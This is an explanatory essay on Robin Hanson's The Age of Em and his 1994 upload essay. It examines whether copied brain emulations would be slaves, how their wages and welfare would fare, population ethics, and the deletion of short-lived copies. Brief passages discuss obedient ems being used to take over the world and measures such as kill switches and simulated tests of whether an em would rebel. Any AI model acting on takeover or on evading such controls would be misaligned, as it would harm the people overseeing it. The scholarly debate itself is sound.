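# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em and whether copied, emulated workers would be slaves

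## Copied minds and falling wages: Hanson's argument of 1994

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the person with that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. Emulations interest economists because they would be skilled workers that anyone with the right hardware could copy, and they interest philosophers because such workers might well have feelings about their situation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research by the time he first wrote about emulations. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of vast numbers of emulations, or "ems", who work for wages close to the cost of running them.

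Some critics call that society slavery. The charge conflates three questions: whether anyone would own the ems, whether their lives would be worth living, and whether it is acceptable to bring such a society about. Workers can be wretched or content whether or not anyone owns them. All three questions come up in an essay Hanson published in 1994, when he still called ems "uploads".

### What an emulation is

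Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

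Engineers can also build a capable machine by writing or training an AI that need not resemble a brain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares an upload to software that a programmer "ports" from one type of computer to another. The programmer needs to know the old program's language but not how the program works. In the same way, someone could run a person's whole brain without knowing how it thinks, if they could model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, and record how that person's units connect and what state each is in.

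Recording the connections destroys the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers currently fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image every slice and trace the neurons from one slice to the next. Hanson expected some people to accept such a destructive scan. He also expected doubts about whether an upload would feel anything, and answered only that it would have to act as if it did, and that many people would therefore believe it did.

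Once an upload exists, copying it is simple. A machine copies the state of the running brain to a second computer while the original keeps running. The two minds start out identical, then grow apart as they have different experiences. A copy of an engineer is already trained, whereas a child takes some twenty years to become a trained adult.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson starts by guessing that designing human-level intelligence from scratch might be so hard that people learn to copy brains first. Human minds would then still be the scarce input in most production, making more of them would be very profitable, and the limits on doing so would be economic and political.

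Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who is an upload and has no view on whether the world should contain more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she decided that the copy would find its life "worth living", by which he means better to have existed than not. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's wage, this depends largely on whether that wage and the interest on any starting capital cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above the minimum, the copy can even start out in debt, with a loan for its hardware that it repays from its earnings.

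The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from the essay. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, so 1,000 lawyers would earn $100,000 each and 2,000 would earn $50,000 each. Three uploads are equally good at the job. Anna will agree to be copied only if the copy would earn at least $60,000 a year. Ben's minimum is $30,000, and Chloe's is $12,000, of which $10,000 would pay for running the copy and a modest life and $2,000 would go to the lender.

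At a wage of $100,000, all three make copies. By the time there are about 1,670 lawyers, the wage has fallen to $60,000 and Anna stops. Ben stops at about 3,330 lawyers. Chloe continues until there are about 8,330 lawyers earning $12,000 each. The human lawyers have left because they can't live on that, and Anna's and Ben's copies have looked for other work. The trade now has eight times as many lawyers as before, almost all of them copies of Chloe.

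In an ordinary labour market, Chloe's low demands would hardly affect wages, because she would fill only one post and clients would still have to pay the going rate for the other 999. But if she can be copied, her copies can fill the rest. The wage then depends on the least demanding qualified upload, even if nearly everyone else finds the terms appalling.

Hanson's argument does require more than one such upload, and a footnote specifies enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Suppose that Chloe's clan, meaning all the copies that descend from her scan, is the only one willing to work for so little, and that its members act together. The clan does best to stop copying when the wage is just under $30,000, where Ben's copies no longer compete. Its 3,330 or so members would then each earn about $18,000 more than their minimum. A second clan with a minimum of $13,000 would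 prevent this, since its copies will take the work at any wage above that. Two or three clans with such low minimums are therefore enough to keep wages down, provided they compete. Hanson also expected some clans to centralise decisions about copying to control prices, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one extra copy to recover what it spent on development. For that reason, wages could stay above the minimum in trades that need long training.

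### From a low wage to subsistence

Chloe's $12,000 reflects her preferences and could be well above a subsistence wage, which just covers what a worker needs to go on existing. For an upload, those needs are mainly hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for a subsistence wage. If values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling somewhere above that level.

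Hanson expects selection to change values. Uploads who accept lower wages get more copies, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay. Hanson also mentions an uglier method, in which experimenters alter an upload with torture or the equivalent of drugs, see what happens, and try again from the same starting point until something works. He does not advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would do it if it worked.

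As a result, Hanson writes in his abstract, most uploads "would value life even when life is hard or short". The short lives are those of copies made for risky ventures. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and faces eviction from its hardware. Many people would regard that as death. Others might compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experiences since the last copying are lost. Hanson expects selection to favour the second attitude.

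In Hanson's account, selection favors clans that earn the best long-term return. Rest and leisure therefore survive where they raise that return, and clans that multiply simply because they enjoy having many copies eventually lose out. The argument doesn't establish that the winners would enjoy their lives, because selection acts on whether an upload agrees to be copied and works well afterwards, and a person might do both out of duty or a compliant nature. Whether poor lives of this kind are good ones became a separate dispute.

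### Theft, property and taxes

The essay describes slavery most directly when it discusses crime. Hanson expects illicit copying to trouble uploads as it troubles software companies, but with far worse results. Pirates could make millions more copies from a single stolen one and keep them hidden, "tortured into working as slaves". Torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence. Hanson therefore imagines that uploads would be somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and might hesitate to travel as data without strong encryption.

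In the rest of his argument, uploads borrow money, work for wages and repay their loans, and the original person consents before being copied. Hanson discusses owning uploads only near the end, where he asks what would happen if they refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He points out that most societies contain groups that could take over by force. Short people could kill all the tall people, for example, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. He says violence is more common between groups that live apart, and lists slaves among those who have rebelled. He therefore recommends letting uploads live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and warns that treating them as property "might be especially unwise".

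Hanson offers that as advice about keeping the peace. He does not argue that uploads have a right not to be owned, or predict that the law would protect them. On other legal matters he mostly raises questions. "One man, one vote" would need revision once a single person can become a million voters. If one copy commits a crime, the law might hold all the copies responsible, and clans could insure themselves against each other.

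Hanson argued that human wages would collapse while total wealth rose. Almost everyone could gain if people held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if a large enough part of upload wages went to repaying those loans. Humans would then live partly on the repayments. If politicians felt forced to act, Hanson would have them tax uploads and copies and pay the proceeds to those who lost out before they banned anything. He adds in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, giving the first uploads a bigger lead.

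The bioethicist James Hughes, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two debated it online in 2006. Hanson replied that the essay was mainly a forecast and that he had never dismissed redistribution. The essay supports him on redistribution, but Hughes also had a point, because it ends by urging readers to help speed up the technology, which goes beyond forecasting. The more useful part of the exchange was about who would count as poor. Copies would have the lowest incomes per head, but the most-copied uploads would be the richest when measured by clan. Humans would have far larger incomes but would also cost far more to keep alive. Hanson asked Hughes whom he would take from and whom he would give to.

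### What the wage argument assumes

The argument assumes that uploads are free to copy themselves, that lenders are free to finance them, and that no cartel is strong enough to restrict their numbers. It also assumes that laws would fail to limit copying. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only move uploading to another country, and that even a world government might miss covert copying. In the debate with Hughes, he said that to hold upload wages far above the cost of making uploads, a government would have to "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all".

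That would be drastic but possible, and there are other ways out. Economists call a society Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, when its population grows until incomes are near subsistence. A world government or a dominant power could prevent this by capping the population everywhere. Without one, countries with very strong defences might be able to cap their own populations and keep everyone else out, but this would not protect the typical income elsewhere unless most countries did the same. Countries that spent everything on adding workers might also fall behind rivals that kept more machines per worker, and have to change course.

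Other ways to avoid falling wages depend less on policy. Economic growth might have no limit, but it would have to outpace a population that grows as fast as factories can build computers. War, disease or other disasters might keep numbers down. Ideas might also spread that lead people to spend their resources on something other than reproduction, though Hanson partly answered this in 1994 by arguing that copying passes on values so faithfully that new ideas have less room to interfere. Of all these possibilities, an enforced cap challenges his argument most directly, and his case against it rests on a political judgement rather than an economic theorem.

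### Where emulation stands in 2026

The essay's first premise has failed, because capable AI arrived before brain emulation and engineers built it without copying anyone's brain. Hanson had allowed in a footnote that 1994 hardware might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer. The failed premise matters for the wage argument, which requires that human minds still be worth hiring. If an AI drafts contracts for less than it costs to run Chloe, no lender will pay for her copies.

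Emulation research has so far reached about the level of the fruit fly. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), scientists have mapped all 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly, but a wiring map is not a working emulation. The virtual fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) walks, grooms and feeds, but it uses simplified neurons and largely lacks learning. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a pointed response from other neuroscientists, who trained a model of a worm's nervous system to make the same kind of fly body walk. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a planned "digital twin" of the human brain, but this will be an AI model trained on scans of about 100 people,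 not an emulation in the sense used here. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, guesses that a first human emulation could come by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and expects the early ones to be generic brains pieced together from many individuals, whereas Hanson's lawyer has to be a copy of a particular person.

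## Is a poor, copied life worth living? The debate before the book

In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicted that most uploads would be poor and that some would live only briefly, but he left open whether such lives would be good. He returned to that question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where people kept asking why the future he forecast didn't horrify him.

### Why copies might accept being ended

In 2008 Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to a debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a clan of millions of workers called Alice. Their training is out of date, and Google is about to evict them from their hardware. Shulman asked why they would accept eviction when they could turn to politics or violence. He argued that if ems were obedient enough to accept it, whoever controlled them could also use them to take over the world.

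Hanson answered in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* (November 2008), reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He saw no need for unusually obedient ems, because in poor societies whose culture supported it, people with an ordinary range of personalities have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. He attributed modern horror at these practices to the "luxurious attitudes" of rich people.

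He also listed ways to prevent revolts without enslaving anyone. Lenders could fit hardware that tracks and disables a body due for repossession. They could train each clan in several trades, so that the clan outlasts any one trade, and use simulations to test how an em behaves when it has a chance to rebel. Other copies of the same em could own the hardware and switch it off. Lenders might have to promise a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow virtual reality, but Hanson expected cultures that didn't need such promises to have a competitive advantage.

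This argument is about whether the society would hold together. It can't show that the lives in it would be good, because Hanson says people came to accept slavery too.

Shulman raised the moral issue in the comments. Hanson had written earlier that year that morality was overrated, and that existing people gain more from deals with each other than from sacrifices for the powerless. Shulman thought largely selfish humans making such a deal would want to avoid the em scenario. Hanson replied that possible people, if they could take part, would rather have "a chance at a short life" than none. When Shulman pointed out that possible people can't take part, Hanson said that anyone alive today with some savings would benefit enormously from unrestrained em growth. That may be true, but an investor's gain is no reason to think the ems' own lives would be worth living.

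### The argument from poor lives

Hanson defended the value of poor ems' lives in *Poor Folks Do Smile* (2009), a post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that lives of continuous torture, in which people would rather be dead, had been rare, and he asked why so many rich people were horrified by a vast future of poor people. In a later post, *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he repeated that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich lives do. For readers unmoved by abstract words, he suggested *Lift Up*, a documentary he had not yet seen, which shows Haitians playing, mourning and rejoicing after a disaster.

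Hanson didn't set his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Most poor people's lives have been worth living.
2. The lives of poor ems would be at least as good.
3. Adding lives worth living makes the world better, if it leaves nobody else worse off.

It follows that a world with trillions of poor ems is better than the same world without them.

The claims about poor people and about ems are factual, once people agree on what makes a life worth living. The claim that extra lives improve the world belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people, and no survey could settle it.

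### What happiness surveys can show

In a note added to *Lift Up Your Eyes*, Hanson listed the world's five happiest nations as Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mexico and Puerto Rico are far above subsistence. He also made the more relevant point that even in poor nations, far more people call themselves "very" or "quite" happy than "not very" or "not at all" happy.

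There is also some evidence that outsiders underrate poor people's lives. In *From wealth to well-being?*, Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) asked people to predict how happy they and others would be at different incomes, then compared the predictions with two national surveys. The predictions were fairly accurate for high incomes, but for low incomes people expected much lower life satisfaction than the surveys had found. Some of the horror at em wages may come from the same mistake.

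On the other side, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers told the Boston Globe (2008) that rich people tend to be happier than poor people. Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), compared average incomes with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2008 and found that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. He warned against romanticizing poverty.

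Neither finding refutes Hanson, who had already granted that rich lives contain more joy. His claim is about a zero point, below which it would have been better never to exist, and none of these surveys identifies that point. People can call themselves "quite happy" or dissatisfied with their housing without judging whether existing was better than not existing. The surveys also reach only people who lived long enough to answer. One commenter on *Poor Folks Do Smile* brought up preventable infant deaths, which matter a good deal to a claim about most poor lives in history. The evidence makes it plausible that most poor adults today are glad to be alive, but it supports much weaker conclusions about medieval peasants and weaker still about emulated workers.

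### Minds that want to live

Hanson thought ems would be better off than poor humans. In a 2015 discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote that poor ems would work long hours but would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and that their surroundings could look luxurious. One commenter replied that comfort gives only limited pleasure, and another that ems who cared about comfort would lose out to ems who cared only about the job. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

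A more serious difficulty comes from Hanson's own prediction that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote a post about uploads who love life but are unhappy anyway. Such minds are possible because a mind can want something without enjoying it, as when addicts crave a drug that no longer gives them pleasure.

An example with invented numbers shows how selection affects the evidence. Suppose a hard life is as likely to be good as bad. Among ordinary people, 95% of those with good lives and 60% of those with bad lives want to go on living. Learning that a person wants to live then raises the chance that their life is good from 50% to about 61%. But selection favours clans whose members would want to go on in either case. Once those clans make up the whole population, everyone wants to live, so the wish to live is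 no longer evidence that a person's life is good.

Even if Hanson's defenders judged whether em lives are worth living by whether ems want more copies of themselves or want to run faster, selection would shape those wishes just as much, since clans that want more copies are the ones that get them.

However, the numbers describe an extreme case. Selection would start with scanned humans, most of whom want to live partly because they like being alive, and it might yield enough willing workers without producing strange minds. Ems might also learn to adjust their own moods, and would presumably make themselves enjoy life more unless that made them worse at their jobs. Making a miserable worker a little happier doesn't seem to reduce output today. So the objection shows that ems' eagerness to live couldn't settle whether their lives were worth living, but it doesn't show that they would be miserable.

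People can also want to continue a life without thinking it worth starting. A translator who joined the discussion of Armstrong's post couldn't say whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad. If asked to approve a second person who would live through the same years, the translator would have wondered why anyone would want to do that. Yet the translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and didn't want to die. So wanting to carry on is at best indirect evidence that a life is worth living in Hanson's sense.

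### Bostrom on willing slaves and efficient workers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a similar problem under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that digital workers might be much like slaves even if nobody literally enslaved them, and that employers might select them for liking it. He imagined workers so devoted that they would give their surplus income back to their employer. One reader called this fanciful, because wages near subsistence leave almost nothing to give back, and said that what matters is whether people will make copies who earn low wages. This objection corrects the example but does not answer Bostrom's worry, since selection for cheap, willing workers could make legal freedom count for very little.

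Death would be treated casually because copies would be so cheap. It would often be convenient to make a copy for a job and then turn it off, which Bostrom regards as in a sense killing a person.

Hanson objected to the comparison with slavery, writing that most humans who ever lived were poor and that a typical poor person's life was not like a slave's. Another participant answered that poor people must also work for others, often at things they hate, and that slaves in many societies had better housing than the poor. The next reply was that most poor people in history were not employees. That is true of peasants who farmed for themselves, but it applies less to ems, who would have to sell their work to pay for the hardware they run on.

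Selection also raises doubts about consent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a digital mind who is like a normal human in essential respects and whose developers secretly monitor her thoughts. They might shape her psychology so that she would agree to this if she knew. The paper argues that such consent is morally objectionable if it rests on earlier deception and brainwashing. It adds that developers might also design Emma to work happily for free. The argument applies to the experimenters in Hanson's 1994 essay, who use torture to alter uploads until something works. It is harder to apply when someone already willing to work for little gives fully informed agreement to a scan and wakes up as a copy with the same preferences, because nobody has deceived or altered that person.

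Bostrom then asks whether hard-working emulations would enjoy themselves, in a passage that Qualia Computing reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He cites surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, but thinks these are largely irrelevant because the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery could set an emulation's mood to almost anything. In his scenario, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood was most profitable, so emulations' happiness would depend on which moods made them most productive.

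Bostrom finds some hope in the fact that people have been at least moderately happy in most times and places, which suggests that happiness is useful. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers, perhaps only because cheerful people looked healthy and popular. The best state for most jobs in an emulation economy might be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes. He describes a runner on a steep treadmill who will get no break until death, 49 years away, and also the opposite case, in which emulations work in virtual mountain palaces and joyful eagerness is the most productive mood. He doesn't claim to know which is more likely, but he recommends keeping some power to intervene and giving emulations a way to end their lives if those lives became permanently worse than nothing.

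Hanson's ems would mostly decide whether to be copied, whereas in Bostrom's scenario investors choose the workers' mood. Under intense competition this difference may not help the ems much, because a clan that chose a pleasant but less productive mood would lose work to one that didn't. Ems could still enjoy their lives if competition were weak enough to allow less productive moods, or if a pleasant mood were also productive.

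Bostrom's bleakest possibility is that efficient workers would feel nothing. Pleasure and pain might not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind, and competition might later replace conscious workers with unconscious ones. Even an economy that began with emulations could lose its conscious workers this way, as successive modifications took them further from the human original. Bostrom called the result "a Disneyland with no children", and Scott Alexander took up the phrase in his Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). Alexander wrote that Hanson saw this kind of future as "not necessarily so bad", and that the two of them had argued about it. Alexander thought that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must eventually eliminate love, family, art and hobbies, because none of them is the most productive use of resources.

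His argument assumes that ems would be heavily edited. Ems copied whole from human brains by people who can't read the code would keep their loves and hobbies for as long as nobody knew how to remove them without breaking something else. A commenter on *Lift Up Your Eyes* also doubted that competition would remove consciousness, since evolution had favoured it in humans. But Bostrom's reasoning about cheerfulness applies here too, because a trait that helped on the savannah need not help in a data centre. Bostrom and Alexander worry that minds which start out with feelings will lose them, whereas Bryan Caplan later objected that ems would never be conscious.

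### Better lives or more of them

Suppose that ems have lives worth living, but only modestly so. On a total view, the better world has more wellbeing overall, while on an average view it has more wellbeing per person. The table compares four worlds using invented scores, where zero is a life just worth living.

| World | Total wellbeing (billions) | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 50 | 500 | 50 |
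| The same humans and 1 trillion ems at 5 | 5,500 | 5.4 |
| The same humans and 100 billion ems at 40 | 4,500 | 40.9 |
| The same humans and 1 trillion ems at −1 | −500 | −0.5 |

The total view favours a trillion poor ems, while the average view favours having none. If the ems' lives are slightly bad instead of slightly good, both views rank that world last. Hanson's conclusion is so attractive on the total view because the population is huge, but with that many ems, a small mistake about their welfare would mean great harm.

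Each view has implications that many people reject. Under the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, thriving one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average view can count a happy child's birth as a loss merely because other people are happier. One commenter on *Poor Folks Do Smile* suggested that rich people might lean towards the average view. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied in the thread that he didn't "get the idea" that it would be better if today's poor had never existed. Another commenter proposed a harder test, which was to ask people whether they would give up having been born if their siblings would then have lived better.

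Armstrong and Hanson argued over the same choice. Hanson said that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human life in history had not been worth living, and must wonder whether his own existence justified all that his ancestors had suffered. Armstrong answered, "I'd prefer that their lives were better, rather than there were more of them." He could hold this without accepting the average view or wishing his ancestors had never lived, since a person can prefer better lives in future without condemning past ones. He also objected to a world with little individual choice, much death and possibly a lot of pain. To avoid it, he said, he would gladly accept a future without mathematicians, academics or any copy of himself.

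Another participant asked Hanson whether people should work to avoid the em future or to bring it about. Hanson said it depended on the alternative. When told to compare it with life now, he called that an unrealistic choice but wrote that the em future "sounds good to me." Humans would be there either way, he said, living about as well as before, and the em future would add trillions of ems with worthwhile lives.

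Hanson's comparison is the easiest one for his side because it keeps the humans' lives the same and assumes the ems' lives are worth living. Armstrong wanted to compare trillions of poor ems with a smaller number of better-off people, and Hanson's answer doesn't address that. Hanson doubted that anyone could choose between such different futures, and thought people could at most make an em world arrive a little sooner or more smoothly.

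In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares people who reject the em future to parents thinking of disowning a child. He advises them to study their descendants' lives first and learn what their descendants enjoy and take pride in. If they still want to disown those descendants after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

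## What The Age of Em says about owning, copying and ending workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) provides the material for that study. Most of the book describes how ems would live, down to the pipes that would cool their cities and how they would swear.

### A forecast under light regulation

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then applies standard findings from physics, economics and other sciences to one detail after another. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, which is his guess about what governments will manage to stop, not advice. In a passage that Econlib (2016) reprints, he expects that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable", including the loss of human wages.

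Hanson makes only modest claims for his analysis. In a passage quoted in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. One of those assumptions was that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, so the higher figure no longer applies.

In the last chapters, Hanson goes beyond forecasting and argues that the em world does well by utilitarian standards. He also recommends speeding up research on cell models, one of the technologies that world would need. He clearly doesn't approve of everything he predicts, since he predicts theft and war, but he thinks the em world would be good overall.

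In that world, developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. By then, competition among copies has pushed almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts their size at possibly billions or even trillions of ems each. Clan members are about as elite as Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed, and the whole era may last only one or two calendar years, which is a thousand years or more for them. Humans live outside the em cities, mostly in comfort, on their investments.

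### Pay, hours and retirement

Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as they experience it). The book again describes their virtual surroundings as comfortable and free of hunger and sickness. In the passages on Econlib, though, Hanson writes only that ems "need not suffer" hunger and sickness, and that they "could be assured" of a comfortable retirement once they can no longer compete. He is describing what would be cheap to provide, not predicting that every em would get it. He also allows that some employers might punish workers with direct pain, but expects this to be rare because employers in advanced industries hardly ever do it today. Caplan later attacked that inference.

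Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, accepted that ems might be happy with this, since most would be copies of people who really like working hard. He still wasn't reassured, and pointed out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment.

In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey asked whether these workers would earn 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thought Hanson had hinted at 50%. A commenter, evidently Hanson because he admits "I should have been clearer", replied that he guessed 10% was typical but that it varied across individuals. That is compatible with the factor of four if the factor is a ceiling on almost all wages and most are far below it.

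The margin above subsistence affects how soon an em can retire. Suppose, with invented prices, that an em costs $10,000 a year to run at working speed. If it earns 10% more than that and saves the difference, it has $1,000 after a year. At 1% interest, the rate Alexander uses in a similar calculation, the savings earn $10 a year. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so $10 a year pays for the em to run at about a thousandth of its working speed for as long as the interest continues. Saving the same $1,000 would take ten years on a wage 1% above subsistence and about ten weeks on a wage 50% above subsistence.

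Slow retirement is therefore affordable on any of these wages, but it may be brief. A typical em that slows down a thousandfold runs at human speed, so if the em era lasts two years, the retiree experiences two years. Hanson acknowledges that the instability of em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. Alexander imagines someone bombing the data centres after the retiree has experienced only a couple of minutes.

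### Who controls an em

Before the book came out, Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand "doesn't tell you if ems would be slaves or fully autonomous citizens". In his summary of the book's chapter on copying, he says that many legal regimes are possible and that his forecast depends mainly on ems usually filling jobs worth a few times their hardware cost. He writes, "Em slavery is possible, but low em wages remove most profits from slave ownership." His dispute with Caplan came to be mainly about whether coercion would be profitable.

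Hanson expects ems to start out free. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that the first ems come from high-income volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. He adds that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change later.

An em that owns itself decides whether anyone may copy it. In a later review of a novel about ems, Hanson predicted that ems would have "local budget-based control over their running speed and copy making". The budget limits this freedom a good deal, because an em can own the data that make up its mind but thinks only while hardware is running, and somebody has to pay for that. Hanson points out that an em short of money can slow down and remain free. But owning itself won't keep an em running if it can't pay at all.

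Clans take over many decisions that individuals make today. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clans raise money, bear legal liability and negotiate over work, and might coach their members through a voice in their heads. In large labour markets, whole teams start together and end or retire together. A copy in such a team could have the full legal right to refuse a job but little practical chance of doing so. If it can leave and keep its wages, it is in a similar position to someone in a strict family firm. If it can't, the clan in effect owns it, even though all the clan's members remember the same childhood.

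A copy may also start life in debt for its own creation. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes this from full-control slavery, in which one owner controls a worker's pain, actions and income. A debtor has to repay a loan but can mostly choose where to work and live. The value of that freedom depends on whether the debtor can ever repay the loan. Suppose the em that costs $10,000 a year to run begins with a debt of $5,000 at 5% interest. At a wage 10% above subsistence, it can repay $1,000 a year and clear the debt in about six years. At 1% above, it can pay only $100 a year, which is less than the first year's interest of $250, so the debt keeps growing. McCluskey's question therefore matters more to an indebted copy than to one saving for retirement.

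Hanson expects that some ems would let anyone copy and run them. His "open source lovers" do this as romantic partners, which gives all other ems a minimum standard for judging a relationship. An em that makes such an offer gives up its veto in advance, without knowing who will run the copies or for what purpose. Users might not pay the copies either. Hanson says that ems "who are paid at all" earn about the same, which allows for some who earn nothing.

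Most ems would fear that kind of exposure. A thief could torture or enslave copies, as Hanson feared in 1994, and could also learn the original's secrets and profit from training that someone else had paid for. Hanson expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage and charitable efforts, and says ems could protect themselves in many ways. They would have a lot to protect, because they could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes. The theft would leave the original untouched and perhaps unaware. A stolen copy might do the same work in the same virtual room as a copy of an em that lets anyone run it, and the only difference would be that the second em had given permission.

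In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander argues that a slave is better off than someone whose boss controls the switch to their reward centre. An em could be in that position even if it were legally free, earned a wage and could veto being copied. Hanson assumes that minds are too complex to redesign but allows for useful tweaks, such as one that suppresses sexual desire, perhaps with a switch the em controls. Alexander expects employers to go further and keep workers on simulated stimulants that stop their attention from wandering. Drugs already do a crude version of this, so it wouldn't require understanding the whole brain first.

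### One hour as a spur

Most work in the em economy is done by spurs, which are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by the time it finishes. Hanson lists auditing as one of their uses, because a spur can examine private information without carrying it away.

Nadia is well rested when a client offers her an hour's work checking some confidential accounts. She agrees to be copied so that one Nadia can carry on with the day while the other does the audit. A machine makes the copy. Both Nadias remember agreeing, and each learns which role it has. The one assigned the audit, called a spur, studies the accounts for what it experiences as an hour, which takes 3.6 seconds at a thousand times human speed. It reports whether the accounts are in order, and then the machine stops it and erases its state. The remaining Nadia collects the fee without having seen the accounts.

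Hanson bases the spur's hour of work on studies of fatigue, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. After an hour, the spur is about 6% below its best and needs six minutes of rest to recover. Starting a fresh copy avoids the break.

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving presumably comes from skipping sleep and leisure. Nadia works 12 hours in 24, so each hour of her work needs two hours of hardware time, and more if she runs faster in her free time, as ems usually do. A spur works for as long as it exists. The drawback is that Nadia learns nothing from the audit. When a commenter on Econlib suggested turning ems off after each task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and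 suppliers.

### Is ending a spur a small loss?

Hanson expects ems to see a spur's ending "as a part of them they choose not to remember". In a passage that Reason quotes, he argues that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, but erasing one made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". He measures the loss by what nobody can replace. After the audit, everything Nadia knew and cared about that morning survives, and only an hour of experience is lost.

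The Reason reviewer responded "Really?" and objected that each spur would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. If so, someone who was conscious during that hour will never be conscious again. Nadia's survival may comfort the spur no more than an identical twin's survival comforts a dying human.

Hanson's old comparison with a forgotten party is better than it first appears, because Nadia has no memory of her spur's hour, just as a drunken guest has no memory of the party. The guest's brain kept running while the spur's hardware stopped, but an em can move to new hardware without anyone thinking it has died, so its survival can't depend on keeping the same hardware. However, the comparison leaves out the fact that Nadia and the spur exist at the same time. For 3.6 seconds there are two minds that could disagree, and if one wants to go on, the other's survival doesn't satisfy that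 wish.

The small-loss view also gets weaker as a copy gets older. Hanson says it isn't clear whether an em's identity fades gradually or changes at some threshold as copies diverge. He also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, which suggests that a copy only a few weeks old may already be a different person.

This disagreement matters a great deal because spurs are so numerous. A machine that ran one-hour spurs back to back at typical speed would end 24,000 of them a day. Hanson's critics would count that as 24,000 killings, while on his view it amounts to less than three years of lost experience, spread over 24,000 small gaps.

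Alexander thinks the answer hardly affects the forecast, because ems who are comfortable with being deleted will volunteer and outcompete the others. He may be right, but their comfort would be poor evidence that deletion is harmless, since they would have been selected for it.

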